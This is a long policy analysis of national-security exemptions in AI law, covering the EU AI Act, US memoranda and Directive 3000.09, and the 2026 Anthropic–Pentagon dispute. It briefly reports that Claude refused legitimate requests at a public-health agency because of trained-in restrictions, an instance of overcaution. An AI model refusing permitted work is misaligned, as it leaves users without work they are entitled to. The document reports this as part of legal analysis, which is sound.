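The principle that EU law still applies when a measure has a security aim is not tied to any one directive. Most likely, the exclusion would stand as a limit on the AI Act but would not free companies from other EU laws. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou welcome the outcome of the 2020 cases but call the Court's reasoning "far from robust". They point out that the judges once treated data storage by telecoms companies as a commercial matter separate from security, and later treated the authorities' access to the same data as part of that commercial matter.

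Data-protection law is the most important of those other laws, since few surveillance tools work without personal data. Vogiatzoglou argues that it still applies to an intelligence service's AI if a company or police force originally collected the data. Her reading would restore a good deal of legal control, but it goes further than the Court did. She and Tzanou call a similarly broad reading debatable in their joint article.

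The rulings also do little about software that a service buys and runs by itself. Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group, can read encrypted messages and switch on a phone's microphone without a telecoms company's help. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou conclude that using it for national security would fall outside EU law. They would replace the test so that EU law applies because of the people whose data a state processes, regardless of who does the processing.

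National constitutions can fill part of the gap. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that police use of data-analysis software from Palantir, an American company, was unconstitutional in Hesse and Hamburg. The ruling did not mention the EU directive on police data. According to Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou, it would be unclear whether EU law applied if a German intelligence service used similar software, but the constitution would still bind the service.

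### National security and public security

The AI Act covers police work to protect public security but excludes national security, so its reach depends on the difference between the two. The Court of Justice of the European Union defines national security as the protection of the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests. This includes preventing and punishing acts, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country's basic political, economic or social order.

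EU law defines public security in terms similar to national security, with references to the functioning of institutions, the survival of the population and even military interests. Terrorism falls under both. The Court distinguishes them by seriousness and timing. A threat to national security must be genuine and present, or at least foreseeable, while the risk of disturbances that affect public security is general and permanent. Vogiatzoglou objects that nobody can turn this distinction into a timetable. A company selling a system cannot know which kind of threat its customer will face.

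The European Commission offers a more practical test based on the task, under which the Act covers any use of AI for law enforcement. Road safety and the administration of justice do not count as national security. The Act also covers Europol, the EU's police agency, and Frontex, its border agency, which is consistent with Article 4(2) because that article protects the powers of member states, not those of EU bodies. Treaty opt-outs may free Denmark and Ireland from some of the Act's bans on police uses.

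A test based on purpose works well for an organisation with one job, but less well for a police unit that gathers intelligence on suspected terrorists, which could describe the same search as a criminal investigation or as protecting the state. Investigate Europe warned in January 2025 that police with "national security concerns" could freely target climate demonstrations and political protests with AI surveillance. The Commission's guidelines, published two weeks later, make that warning look overstated, because ordinary protest policing is a public-security task. But because the guidelines make purpose decisive, a government could still claim that its police were acting for national security on a particular day.

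Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou explain that if someone challenged a government that did so, the Court would require it to show specifically why it needed to depart from EU law. But people under secret surveillance rarely know that they have anything to challenge. Until a case reaches the Court, the Commission and national authorities have to enforce the limits of the exclusion, and Vogiatzoglou expects their approaches to differ from country to country. Tech Policy Press notes that governments often classify these programmes, which makes them hard to identify. Nobody outside government can therefore say how often officials apply the term too broadly.

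### The Council of Europe convention and the United Nations

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Schwab and colleagues describe it as the only binding international treaty on AI. Under Article 3, a state "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national-security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law, including human rights, and the state's democratic institutions. The same article excludes national defence from the convention entirely.

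The AI convention lets states exempt national security on certain conditions, whereas the AI Act excludes it outright. The conditions add little new law, because the European Convention on Human Rights already binds every EU member state. That treaty does not exclude national security, which is why Vogiatzoglou finds the exemption in the AI convention hard to justify. The European Court of Human Rights reviews security measures and has held that the concept of national security has limits. Someone harmed by an intelligence service's use of AI could therefore still bring a case afterwards. But the exemption removes the AI convention's duty to assess risks and impacts, which might have prevented the harm.

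The UN General Assembly's first general resolution on AI, in 2024, covered only the non-military domain, as did the 2025 resolution that set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. Diplomats discuss military AI separately, in disarmament forums. Excluding only military uses leaves out less than the European wording does, since an intelligence service's surveillance of civilians need not be military. UN bodies could in principle discuss such surveillance, but neither resolution places binding duties on governments.

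### National laws

South Korea's AI Framework Act, which took effect in January 2026, excludes AI developed and used solely for national defence or national security, as specified by presidential decree. The government therefore has to define the excluded purposes in advance, whereas in the EU the user decides whether its own use is excluded. The executive can also widen the list without going back to parliament.

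The bill that Brazil's Senate passed in December 2024 has a narrower exclusion, for systems developed and used solely for national defence. To qualify, an intelligence service would have to argue that its work counted as defence. Schwab and colleagues still listed the bill as unenacted at the end of July 2026.

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have excluded products, services and activities under the direction or control of the defence minister or the heads of the country's two main intelligence agencies. A test based on control is much easier to apply than one based on purpose, but it would also have exempted the defence ministry's routine office software. The bill lapsed in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended.

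It is harder to say how common such exemptions are worldwide. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions that have no leading AI developer of their own, including the EU, and found that exemptions comparable to the EU's "recur across the sample", but did not count them. They also left defence and national-security instruments out of their dataset, because governments often don't publish these and a researcher cannot tell an unpublished rule from one that does not exist. The survey therefore supports little more than the claim that such exemptions are common, which fits Cheverton's finding that the most wide-ranging frameworks exclude military uses.

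The survey has more information on the duties an agency might want to be exempt from. Only 22 per cent of the provisions it recorded are in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally requires developers of general-purpose models to evaluate them, although South Korea has binding duties on risk management. Japan and Kenya have only non-binding provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibited uses and incident reporting. South Africa had no relevant provisions after it withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026. An exclusion in the EU or South Korea therefore frees a security agency from binding obligations, but in much of the rest of the sample it would mainly free the agency from recommendations.

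## What rules apply to AI inside US defence and intelligence agencies?

American defence and intelligence agencies have their own AI rules. Most come from the president or the Pentagon, not Congress, so the president or Pentagon leaders can withdraw them. In June 2026 President Trump rescinded the general rules that President Biden had issued in 2024 and ordered officials to write new ones. The most detailed remaining public rule is a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, which does not cover most intelligence work.

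### Where the civilian rules stop

Federal information-security law defines the national security systems that the civilian memorandum leaves out, including those that contractors run for an agency. A system qualifies if it is used for intelligence, for code-making and code-breaking related to national security, or for commanding military forces. Equipment that is an integral part of a weapon also qualifies. So does any system critical to a military or intelligence mission, unless it is routine business software such as payroll or logistics. A system also qualifies if its information must stay classified at all times.

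Most of these tests depend on what a system does, regardless of which agency owns it. The civilian memorandum would normally apply to AI the Pentagon bought to process its payroll. It would not cover a Treasury tool for intelligence on terrorist financing. The last test depends on secrecy, so an agency could put an ordinary tool, such as a document summariser, outside the civilian rules by building it into a classified system. The separate exemption for intelligence agencies matters only for their AI outside these systems.

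In 2023, before Biden's rules were final, Just Security argued that this boundary would free significant parts of the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security from basic checks and lead to a separate, probably weaker, set of rules. Its examples included social media monitoring and the Automated Targeting System, which uses secret algorithms to pick out travellers for extra scrutiny. In 2017 the department's inspector general criticised five social media monitoring pilots for failing to measure whether they worked. Some of these programmes may not legally be national security systems, so they are imperfect evidence about the exemption. But they show that security agencies use such tools on ordinary people inside the United States, and that an agency left to itself may not check whether a tool works.

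### What the 2024 framework required

Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for a national security memorandum on AI, which he signed on 24 October 2024 and which is known as NSM-25 (the law firm Covington, *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2024). The detailed rules were in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which covered AI in national security systems. Every federal use of AI had to come under either the framework or the civilian rules, apart from a few activities such as basic research.

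The framework banned nine uses of AI. For example, agencies could not use it to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion or ethnicity from biometrics alone. They also could not let AI make the final decision on an asylum claim, or remove the human from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

Several of the bans allowed the restricted use under certain conditions. Agencies could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike if they had tested it rigorously and had trained staff oversee the estimate. An intelligence report could rely solely on AI if it gave readers a clear warning. Other bans, such as the one on "unlawfully" suppressing free speech, restated existing law. Breaking Defense (2024) judged that the aim was to regulate sensitive uses rather than ban them.

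The framework focused mainly on high-impact uses. It defined these much as the civilian memorandum does, but also included risks to national security. Some activities were presumed to be high-impact, including classifying a person as a suspected terrorist in a way that could affect their liberty or job, and work on dangerous chemical or biological materials. Activities on the civilian memorandum's list were also presumed to be high-impact, but only if they took place in the United States, affected US persons (mainly citizens and permanent residents) or concerned immigration. An agency that did the same things to foreigners abroad had to decide for itself whether the general definition applied.

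Live identification from faces alone was presumed to be high-impact if it was for "military or law enforcement action". If an American agency had run the street cameras described earlier only to learn whom a foreign agent was meeting, it could have argued that it planned no such action.

Agencies had 180 days, until late April 2025, to start following minimum practices for high-impact AI, including systems already in use. They had to write a risk and impact assessment that covered the AI's purpose, its possible failures and the quality of its data. They could not use the AI unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks. They also had to test the system in a realistic setting, look for significant differences in accuracy between demographic groups, train operators not to rely on it too heavily, and keep monitoring it.

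An independent reviewer also had to evaluate each system, though only "to the extent practicable". The requirement for independence was weak, as in the civilian rules, because the reviewer could be the agency's Chief AI Officer, who could also waive the practices.

The minimum practices gave federal staff more protection than anyone else. Agencies had to tell employees when AI had contributed to an adverse decision about their job or security clearance, and give them a way to dispute it with a human where practicable. They gave no such right to a traveller whom the same agency had classified as a threat. Agencies have good reasons not to tell a suspected spy about an investigation, but those reasons don't apply to everyone a system might misclassify.

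### Waivers under the framework

The waiver rules largely followed the civilian ones. The Chief AI Officer alone could grant a waiver, after a written finding about one application, and could renew it each year without limit. The framework added a ground for waivers, that compliance would cause exceptionally grave damage to national security. The officer also had to consult the agency's civil liberties and privacy officials or other relevant officials. The nine bans could not be waived.

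The officer had to inform agency leaders immediately, and the head of the department and the president's national security adviser within three days, compared with the 30 days that civilian rules allow. The civil liberties officers then had to include every waiver, with its justification, in their annual reports. The defence secretary, the director of national intelligence and other department heads were to publish only how many waivers they had granted and how many were still active. The public could have seen the number rise, but not whether the waivers concerned translation software or terrorist watchlists.

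The bans and practices also depended entirely on the executive branch. The framework created no rights that anyone could enforce in court, and a later president could cancel it.

### What replaced it in June 2026

Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The phrase doesn't name the framework, but officials wrote the framework to carry out NSM-25, so both have probably ended. If so, the minimum practices bound agencies for a little over thirteen months.

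Some general principles took effect at once. The White House memorandum requires national-security AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It bars agencies from using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and makes commanders and agency heads accountable for compliance. Unlike the framework, it doesn't list high-impact uses or set out steps to complete before use. Its public text has no equivalent of the ban on removing humans from nuclear decisions, though a classified annex might.

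The steps were to come in a new policy from the Office of Management and Budget and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security policy for these systems across government. Trump gave them 90 days, until 3 September 2026, and told them to include reporting requirements. Standard test methods were due a month later, to be published only "where appropriate". It is unclear whether officials met either deadline. Agencies may still follow internal policies they wrote under the 2024 framework, because Trump told them to revise those policies only once the new guidance existed. An outsider cannot say with confidence what an intelligence agency must do in December 2026 before it uses AI to help compile a terrorist watchlist.

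The White House blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed AI adoption while competitors deployed it with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. It also promised to keep oversight rigorous. EPIC, an American privacy-rights group, replied in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

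It isn't clear from the text alone which of them is right, because a strong new policy could restore most of what the framework required. But the order of events supports the critics. When the Trump administration replaced the civilian rules in 2025, it set out the seven new practices in the same document that ended the old ones. For national security, it ended the old practices and left their replacements for later. The 2024 framework was closer to the civilian rules than Just Security had feared, but because it was a separate document, Trump could cancel it without changing the rules for other agencies.

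### Directive 3000.09 and the two senior reviews

Under the 2024 framework, an older Pentagon policy continued to govern weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, is the second version of a 2012 directive. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, although software may find and rank the candidates.

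Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. They are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior officer in the armed forces. At this stage they mostly examine the design. They check that commanders will be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request more input. There must also be a testing plan and a preliminary legal review.

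A second review takes place before the weapon is fielded, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the research chief. The three reviewers need evidence that tests have assessed the weapon's reliability under realistic conditions, including enemy attempts to defeat it, and have shown that engineers can reprogramme it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Operators must have adequate training and clear ways to switch functions on and off, and lawyers must have completed a full review.

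The testing duties also apply to semi-autonomous weapons, whatever purchasing route the Pentagon uses. Evaluators must look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning actions nobody designed the system to take, and the armed service that owns the weapon must watch for changes that call for more tests. If a new version differs substantially in its algorithms, targets or operating environment, it goes back through both senior reviews. For AI that suppliers update every few weeks, how often updates trigger new reviews therefore depends largely on how officials interpret "substantially".

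The directive does not ban any type of weapon. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, said so when the 2023 version came out and added that the directive does not cover science and technology work, according to Breaking Defense. Tests, exercises and experiments don't count as fielding, so a unit can try out a weapon before the second review.

### What the directive leaves out

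Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior reviews. Semi-autonomous weapons are the largest group. The second group is supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and fire only at objects such as incoming missiles. The third is supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The fourth is weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, which would include some kinds of jamming.

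These exemptions are relatively narrow and make sense on the whole. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop a missile, the target is a machine, and an operator can intervene. The weapons still need tests and a legal review, and the department's purchasing rules must require officials to document why a weapon qualifies.

The directive does not apply at all to a separate list of exclusions, which includes autonomous cyber tools, unarmed vehicles and any system that is not a weapon system. That last exclusion leaves a gap around software that recommends targets. If the Pentagon had built Israel's Lavender, for example, it would probably count as intelligence software and fall outside the directive. If officials instead treated it as part of a weapon, it would be semi-autonomous, because humans choose the targets, and would still be exempt from the senior reviews.

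Until June 2026, the framework's practices for high-impact AI would probably have covered such software. Whether it is covered now depends on the new policy. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would close much of the gap, but it would also bring a great deal of ordinary analytical software under weapons rules.

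### The waiver for urgent military need

In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defence may waive the senior reviews. Any of the under secretaries who conduct them, or the vice chairman, may request a waiver. The directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review still apply, so even an urgent weapon should have had some testing. The waiver removes the step in which three people outside the programme look at the results and decide whether they are good enough.

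The directive does not define urgent need, limit how long a waiver lasts or require the reviews to take place later. It also does not require a written justification or a report to anyone outside the department, so any duty to tell Congress would have to come from statute. The cancelled 2024 framework was stricter on nearly all these points, even though it governed less dangerous systems. One possible defence of the directive's loose terms is that the deputy secretary, as the department's second-ranking official, can expect to take the blame if a weapon goes wrong and so has a reason to be careful. That reason holds only if others find out about the waiver.

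### The pending revision

In NSPM-11 Trump also ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. CSIS notes that the policy had never had a fixed revision cycle of this kind. Previously the department had to reissue, update or cancel its directives only every ten years. The law firm Crowell & Moring thought the change could be radical, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published that July, Tan (2026) called for a more modest update to the definitions.

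No new version appears to be public as of early December 2026, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 text is the latest available. Annual reviews could keep the tests up to date with the technology, which the ten-year cycle could not, but they also give officials a chance each year to loosen the rules.

### The January 2026 strategy

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's "Barrier Removal Board" was already another way around internal rules, because it can waive non-statutory requirements. In the strategy that created it, he told officials to approach risk "as if we were at war", and Air University quotes him as saying "we are blowing up" the barriers, which included testing. The strategy's text sets no criteria or time limit for these waivers and no duty to report them.

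Directive 3000.09's requirements are not set by statute, so on a literal reading the board could waive the weapons tests that the urgent-need waiver leaves in place. But the strategy never mentions the directive, and the directive lets only the deputy secretary waive senior reviews. Pentagon lawyers could reasonably conclude that the board has no authority over autonomous weapons, but neither document settles the question.

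The strategy also changes the incentives of the people who are supposed to check AI. Under the directive, the Chief Digital and AI Office monitors AI in weapons and issues guidance on how to test it. Hegseth has now told the same office to set targets for deployment speed and to rank dozens of projects by "speed and impact". Future funding will depend mainly on measures of a system's use and its effect on missions. A tester who delays a system for three months to investigate an odd failure would make those measures worse.

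Hegseth argues that use in the field is a better test than a long formal process. He wants operators to report problems within days and developers to fix them quickly, and he told the office to set criteria for sound experiments. This is sensible for some of the strategy's projects. GenAI.mil, for example, gives commercial AI models to about three million military and civilian staff, and if a model drafts a poor memo, somebody can rewrite it. But another project develops AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". An error there that testers would have caught in a simulation might kill people before anyone reports it.

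### Cuts at the testing office

The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is the Pentagon's main independent check on weapons tests. Congress created it in 1983 so that someone other than the service buying a weapon would judge whether it worked. Under Directive 3000.09, the office develops standards for realistic tests of autonomous weapons, approves the test plans for major programmes, and evaluates whether the weapons it oversees have met those standards.

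In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by about half, from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior executive). He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

The cut did not abolish any tests, the armed services still run their own, and the office may have had more staff than it needed. But the directive requires "sufficient confidence" that failures will be rare and limited, and someone has to judge whether test results meet that standard. With half the staff, the office must examine fewer weapons or examine each less closely, just as the strategy requires many more AI systems, delivered faster. The services have the expertise to fill the gap, but they would be judging weapons they want to acquire.

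### What Congress requires

Statutory duties matter more after these changes, because a new presidential memorandum cannot cancel them. Congress usually sets these duties in the yearly defence authorisation acts. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, lists three binding requirements in the act for fiscal 2026: security frameworks for AI, teams from several offices to assess AI, and "sandboxes", controlled environments where staff can try out AI tools. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* reports that both the House and Senate committee versions included the teams, which were to manage, oversee and assess models.

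These duties require the department to build the capacity to evaluate AI, but they do not require each system to pass a test before use. The 2024 framework did impose that requirement on high-impact AI.

Congress began to consider firmer limits in 2026, after the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over contract terms on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a committee approved such limits, apparently for the fiscal 2027 defence act. They would take effect only if both chambers passed the same text and it became law.

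## Can a supplier's terms limit uses that the rules exempt?

Where the law exempts a government use of AI, the supplier's contract may be the only limit from outside the government. In 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, an American AI company, from its supply chain after the company refused to drop two such limits. Two federal courts reached opposite conclusions about the exclusion.

### From contract talks to exclusion

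American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute in detail. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these terms as a danger at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

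That autumn, while the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth made the request general policy, ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The order was part of the strategy that created his Barrier Removal Board.

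Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets an agency exclude a supplier from its purchases. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The government later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's order about contractors.

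On 3 March Hegseth made formal designations under two statutes, and on 9 March Anthropic challenged them in two courts. The California court suspended one designation on 26 March. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other on 8 April. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military purchasing during an active conflict.

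### Who should decide

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The serious argument behind this rhetoric is that voters can remove a president but did not choose Anthropic's managers, and that another company might forbid uses for much worse reasons. A supplier might also add restrictions once the armed forces depend on its product. In Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), the government's lawyer warns of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

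Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, raised a more practical objection. He said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic offered exceptions to its prohibitions only if the Pentagon called the company in real time to request them. If his account is right, the offer was unworkable, because a commander under attack cannot wait for a vendor's approval.

Anthropic agreed that the government makes military decisions, and Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular operation. He argued that the product was unsuitable because Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and because existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals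 court the government could decline to buy a model that did not meet its needs.

The government is right that a company should not decide what the armed forces may do. But a company that declines to supply AI for one use does not decide that, as long as the Pentagon can buy from someone else. The government also assumes that elected lawmakers have already settled which uses are lawful. They have settled little about autonomous weapons, and the most detailed limits are in the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09. Surveillance law is more developed, so the dispute there is mainly about whether the law has kept up with the technology.

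### Two statutes, two rulings

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled that Hegseth's designation under the first statute was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In a four-page memorandum, the main written justification for the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". But on 4 March, the day after the designation, he had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Lin found it hard to believe that Michael really feared sabotage.

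She also ruled that the designation did not fit the statute, which covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. In her view, Congress was worried about covert attacks, not open disagreements over contract terms. The government had first argued that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation. It dropped that claim after the company submitted evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version, but the Pentagon tests each new model and decides whether to install it.

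The appeals court upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to "deny" or "disrupt" its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, gave those words their dictionary meanings. To manipulate something can simply mean to control it skilfully, and to deny something can simply mean to decline to grant it. The majority therefore considered what Anthropic does and treated its motives as irrelevant, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

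In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority relied on two pieces of evidence. First, restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. Second, a dispute over whether the contract allowed a use of Claude in an overseas military operation had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would do what the department needed.

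Both points look weaker beside Lin's findings. The refusals that the government stressed in her court occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to the overseas operation. But the majority's concern does not depend entirely on these incidents. A buyer that cannot see why a model refuses a task may reasonably worry about when it will refuse again. That worry applies to every supplier's models, though, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" AI.

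The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces its reasoning. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon still gave it contracts. Hegseth acted only when the company rejected a term he considered essential, so the majority concluded that the refusal, not the campaigning, led to the designation.

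Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute and did not decide the free-speech question. She concluded from the wording and legislative history that Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a security risk if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon finds unreasonable.

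Both courts could be right about the statutes, because one requires an "adversary" and the other covers "any person". Their views on retaliation are much harder to reconcile, since both considered Hegseth's post of 27 February and the same breakdown in talks. They also disagreed about urgency. The 2018 Act normally gives a supplier notice and a chance to respond beforehand, but an agency head may postpone both when an urgent security interest requires immediate action. The appeals court accepted that Anthropic had a fair chance to respond afterwards. Lin, who was considering the first designation, found no urgency that would justify denying Anthropic that chance beforehand.

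The most important point for other suppliers is Henderson's warning that, if the ruling stands, a company's open insistence on a restriction can itself become legal grounds for excluding it. CCIA, a technology trade association, argues that the ruling treats transparent licensing terms as if they were hostile acts. CCIA is not neutral, because its members sell to the government and it supported Anthropic in court, but it describes the same consequence as Henderson.

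Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are too few to support a confident forecast. The request was still undecided when he wrote on 20 November, and there appears to have been no decision by early December. The September ruling stands for now, so the victory in California does not make Claude eligible again for the purchases that the second designation covers.

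### The lawful-use clause and other suppliers

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had "many other vendors" that had never raised such concerns. One of them, OpenAI, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked message to his staff, Amodei called the "safety layer" in that agreement "safety theater". He was criticizing a direct competitor that had just taken a major customer from Anthropic.

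OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told employees a few days later that they might approve of one military operation and not another, but said, "You don't get to weigh in on that." Techdirt quotes the remark from a partial transcript that CNBC reviewed. Amodei had said much the same about particular operations, but he disagreed with the Pentagon over whether a supplier may rule out whole categories of use in advance.

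Hegseth's lawful-use clause prevents suppliers from limiting exempt uses in new Pentagon contracts. The contracts must permit any use that isn't already illegal, so an exemption in the law also removes the contractual limit. A supplier could try to protect itself by having the Pentagon promise in the contract to follow an existing policy, such as Directive 3000.09. That promise would offer little protection unless the contract fixed the version, because the Pentagon could change its obligations by revising the directive. Hegseth's order covers only the Pentagon's own contracts, so it does not by itself settle the terms for civilian agencies or the CIA.

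### What a contract can do that a statute cannot

A contract can restrict uses that a statute exempts. Anthropic's two prohibitions applied inside classified military systems, where the civilian AI rules don't apply, and they didn't require a vote in Congress. A developer may also know more than legislators about where its model fails. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from Anthropic's understanding of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A company can also revise its terms when it releases a better model, while Congress might take years to amend a law.

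Enforcement is a much bigger problem. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the restrictions on the Pentagon were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or enforce the terms by technical means. The government version of Claude recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores. If an analyst had used Claude to build files on thousands of Americans, Anthropic would probably not have known.

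A company can ask how its model is being used, but that has risks too. When an Anthropic executive asked another contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation, Michael cited the question as a sign of hostility. A contractual right to audit would give the company a stronger basis for asking. Secrecy would not necessarily prevent an audit, since Anthropic already had clearance for classified projects. But a Pentagon agency had granted that clearance, so the auditor's access would depend on the organisation it was auditing. Congress could instead require agencies to keep usage records and show them to an inspector general or a congressional committee, whose access would continue after a contract ended.

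A developer can train a model to refuse certain tasks instead of monitoring how its customer uses it. This method is imprecise, as the public-health agency found when Claude refused legitimate requests. The buyer also still makes the final choice, because it can test the model and reject it. After the September ruling, the buyer may be able to cite those refusals as a reason to exclude the developer from other work.

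If the government breaks the terms, a supplier can sue or refuse to sell newer models, but Anthropic could not switch off a model that the Pentagon had already installed. People under surveillance are not parties to the contract and usually could not enforce it. A statute can give them a right to sue, although secrecy would still make it hard to learn that they had a case.

Contracts also don't last long. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was for two years, and the Pentagon sought new terms within months, when it wanted to use Claude on another platform. A statute remains in force until Congress changes it, regardless of who is president or which company supplies the model.

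The greatest weakness of a supplier's terms is that the buyer can change suppliers. Even Lin, who ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim, said that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Anthropic's limits applied only to Claude and would not stop the Pentagon from doing the same things with a competitor's model. A supplier has more bargaining power if nobody else can match its product, but then its refusal does begin to resemble a veto, and the government has more reason to compel the supplier. The government also regulates Anthropic. Techdirt reports that in June 2026 the company shut down access to two new models after the administration imposed export controls on them. A statute that banned a use would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought, so no company would lose business to a less scrupulous competitor by refusing to support that use.

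## When may an AI system be used before its checks are complete?

A statute or a supplier's terms can ban a use of AI outright. More often, the law allows a use once someone has checked it, and the hard cases arise when there is no time to finish the check. The EU AI Act has three provisions that let the police start using a system and request approval afterwards. American civilian agencies have no such emergency procedure, but they can waive their testing rules or exempt a project as a pilot.

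### Six design elements

The effect of a time-based exemption depends on six design elements. The trigger is the situation that allows the user to go ahead. The decision-maker is the person or body that can give or refuse permission. The time limit sets how long the user may wait before asking for permission, and sometimes how long the permission lasts. The later application is the request the user makes after use begins, including what it must show. The last two are the consequence of a refusal and the record left for regulators or the public.

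A weak safeguard can undermine a strong one. A 24-hour deadline achieves little if the user alone decides what is urgent and nobody else learns that the system was used. Likewise, a strict court achieves little if the user can keep the results after being refused approval.

The three European provisions differ on nearly all six elements. The current rules on live identification are in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the AI Act. Article 46 covers systems whose conformity assessment is unfinished, and the European Commission's *Article 26* covers searches of recordings.

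| Element | Live identification (Article 5) | Unassessed system (Article 46) | Search of recordings (Article 26(10)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Justified urgency, for one of the permitted purposes | Urgency for exceptional reasons of public security, or an imminent threat to life or safety | None needed |
| Decision-maker | Court or independent authority | Market surveillance authority | Court, or an authority whose decisions a court can review |
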